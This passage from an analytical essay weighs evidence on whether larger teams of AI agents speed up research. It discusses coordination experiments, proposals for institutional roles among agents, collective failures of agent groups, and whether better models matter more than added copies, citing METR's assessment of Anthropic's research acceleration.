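Today's plateaus may also reflect a lack of training. Epoch AI expects large gains from teams only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context. It believes most economically relevant tasks can be divided that way, but acknowledges that the share is unknown. AI research may be harder to divide, since the result of one experiment often determines which to run next.

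In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches managers, writes that he had expected people to spend a long time working out how to organise agents, much as they do when building a company. By October 2026 he had concluded that AI can learn to organise work too.

Some of the behaviour in Zhan and colleagues' logs supports Trammell. Two workers on the pandoc team of 128 devised their own procedure, in which whoever wrote a change updated and tested it, then sent it to a colleague to check and merge. Other workers adopted the procedure. After some failures, they revised it so that the colleague could also update and test the change. In Trammell's terms, the agents had improved their own parallelization technology during the task, although the logs don't show how much faster the procedure made them.

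Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organised teams did much worse, and the typical team was slower than a single agent. The models, tasks and harnesses also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether agents have become better at organising themselves. No experiment described so far has measured λ before and after training agents to cooperate.

#### Roles and rules

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that researchers should put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. They see earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, as changes in how people worked together rather than improvements in individual minds. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. By analogy, a society of agents could achieve things that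 none of its members understands. They suggest giving agents well-defined roles, as in a courtroom. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles.

If copies of one model act as judge, attorney and jury, they are likely to overlook the same things, as reviewers in the Society of AI Scientists did. People mostly don't have this problem, and the courtroom comparison leaves it out. Because of this problem, an institution for agents may need to rely on tests, separate data or different models.

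*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply to the essay, raises the broader objection that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent. For example, De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of 50 agents often settled on positions that the agents tended to reject when asked alone.

Experiments support the narrower claim that organisation helps. The organised network of 16 agents that Asaria and colleagues cite did better than independent agents on the same budget, but this was at only one team size. Showing that institutions raise λ would require evidence that the advantage grows with team size.

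Evans and colleagues argue for larger teams, but they also report that the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 resembles a debate among different perspectives, and that encouraging this debate improves accuracy. If a single agent already gets some of the benefit of discussion, adding others to discuss the same question should help less. This may be one reason stronger models have gained less from teammates in several experiments.

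### Better models

Research could also accelerate without any change in λ if each agent became faster or more capable. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people. If thinking is the bottleneck, making every agent ten times as fast makes the whole team ten times as fast. Achieving the same speedup by adding agents would take 27 times as many if λ is 0.7 and 316 times as many if it is 0.4. Improving each agent therefore becomes more valuable relative to adding copies as the exponent falls.

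Faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run, so experiments could still limit how fast research moves. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to surpass people at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. That would make experiments much easier to carry out, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

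Trammell suggests other ways automated research could speed up. Agents may get better at judging which ideas to pursue, and developers may eventually build groups of agents that think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size. Such agents would repeat less of one another's work, which might also raise λ.

Several coding experiments suggest that, for now, better models matter more than larger teams. Carlini's compiler became possible only with a better model, and on the hard ProgramBench tasks, a team's advantage over one agent shrank by about two thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The exponent may fall as models improve, but the advantage could also have shrunk because a stronger agent passes more tests alone, which leaves a team less room to improve. Harder tasks would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

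Measurements of real research don't yet separate the effect of better models from the effect of more copies. In a passage that Smith quotes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR rules out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the late-2025 acceleration in Anthropic's research, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also combines the effects of more capable agents, faster engineering and additional copies. A laboratory could isolate the effect of additional copies by giving research groups the same model and the same chips for experiments, but different numbers of agents.
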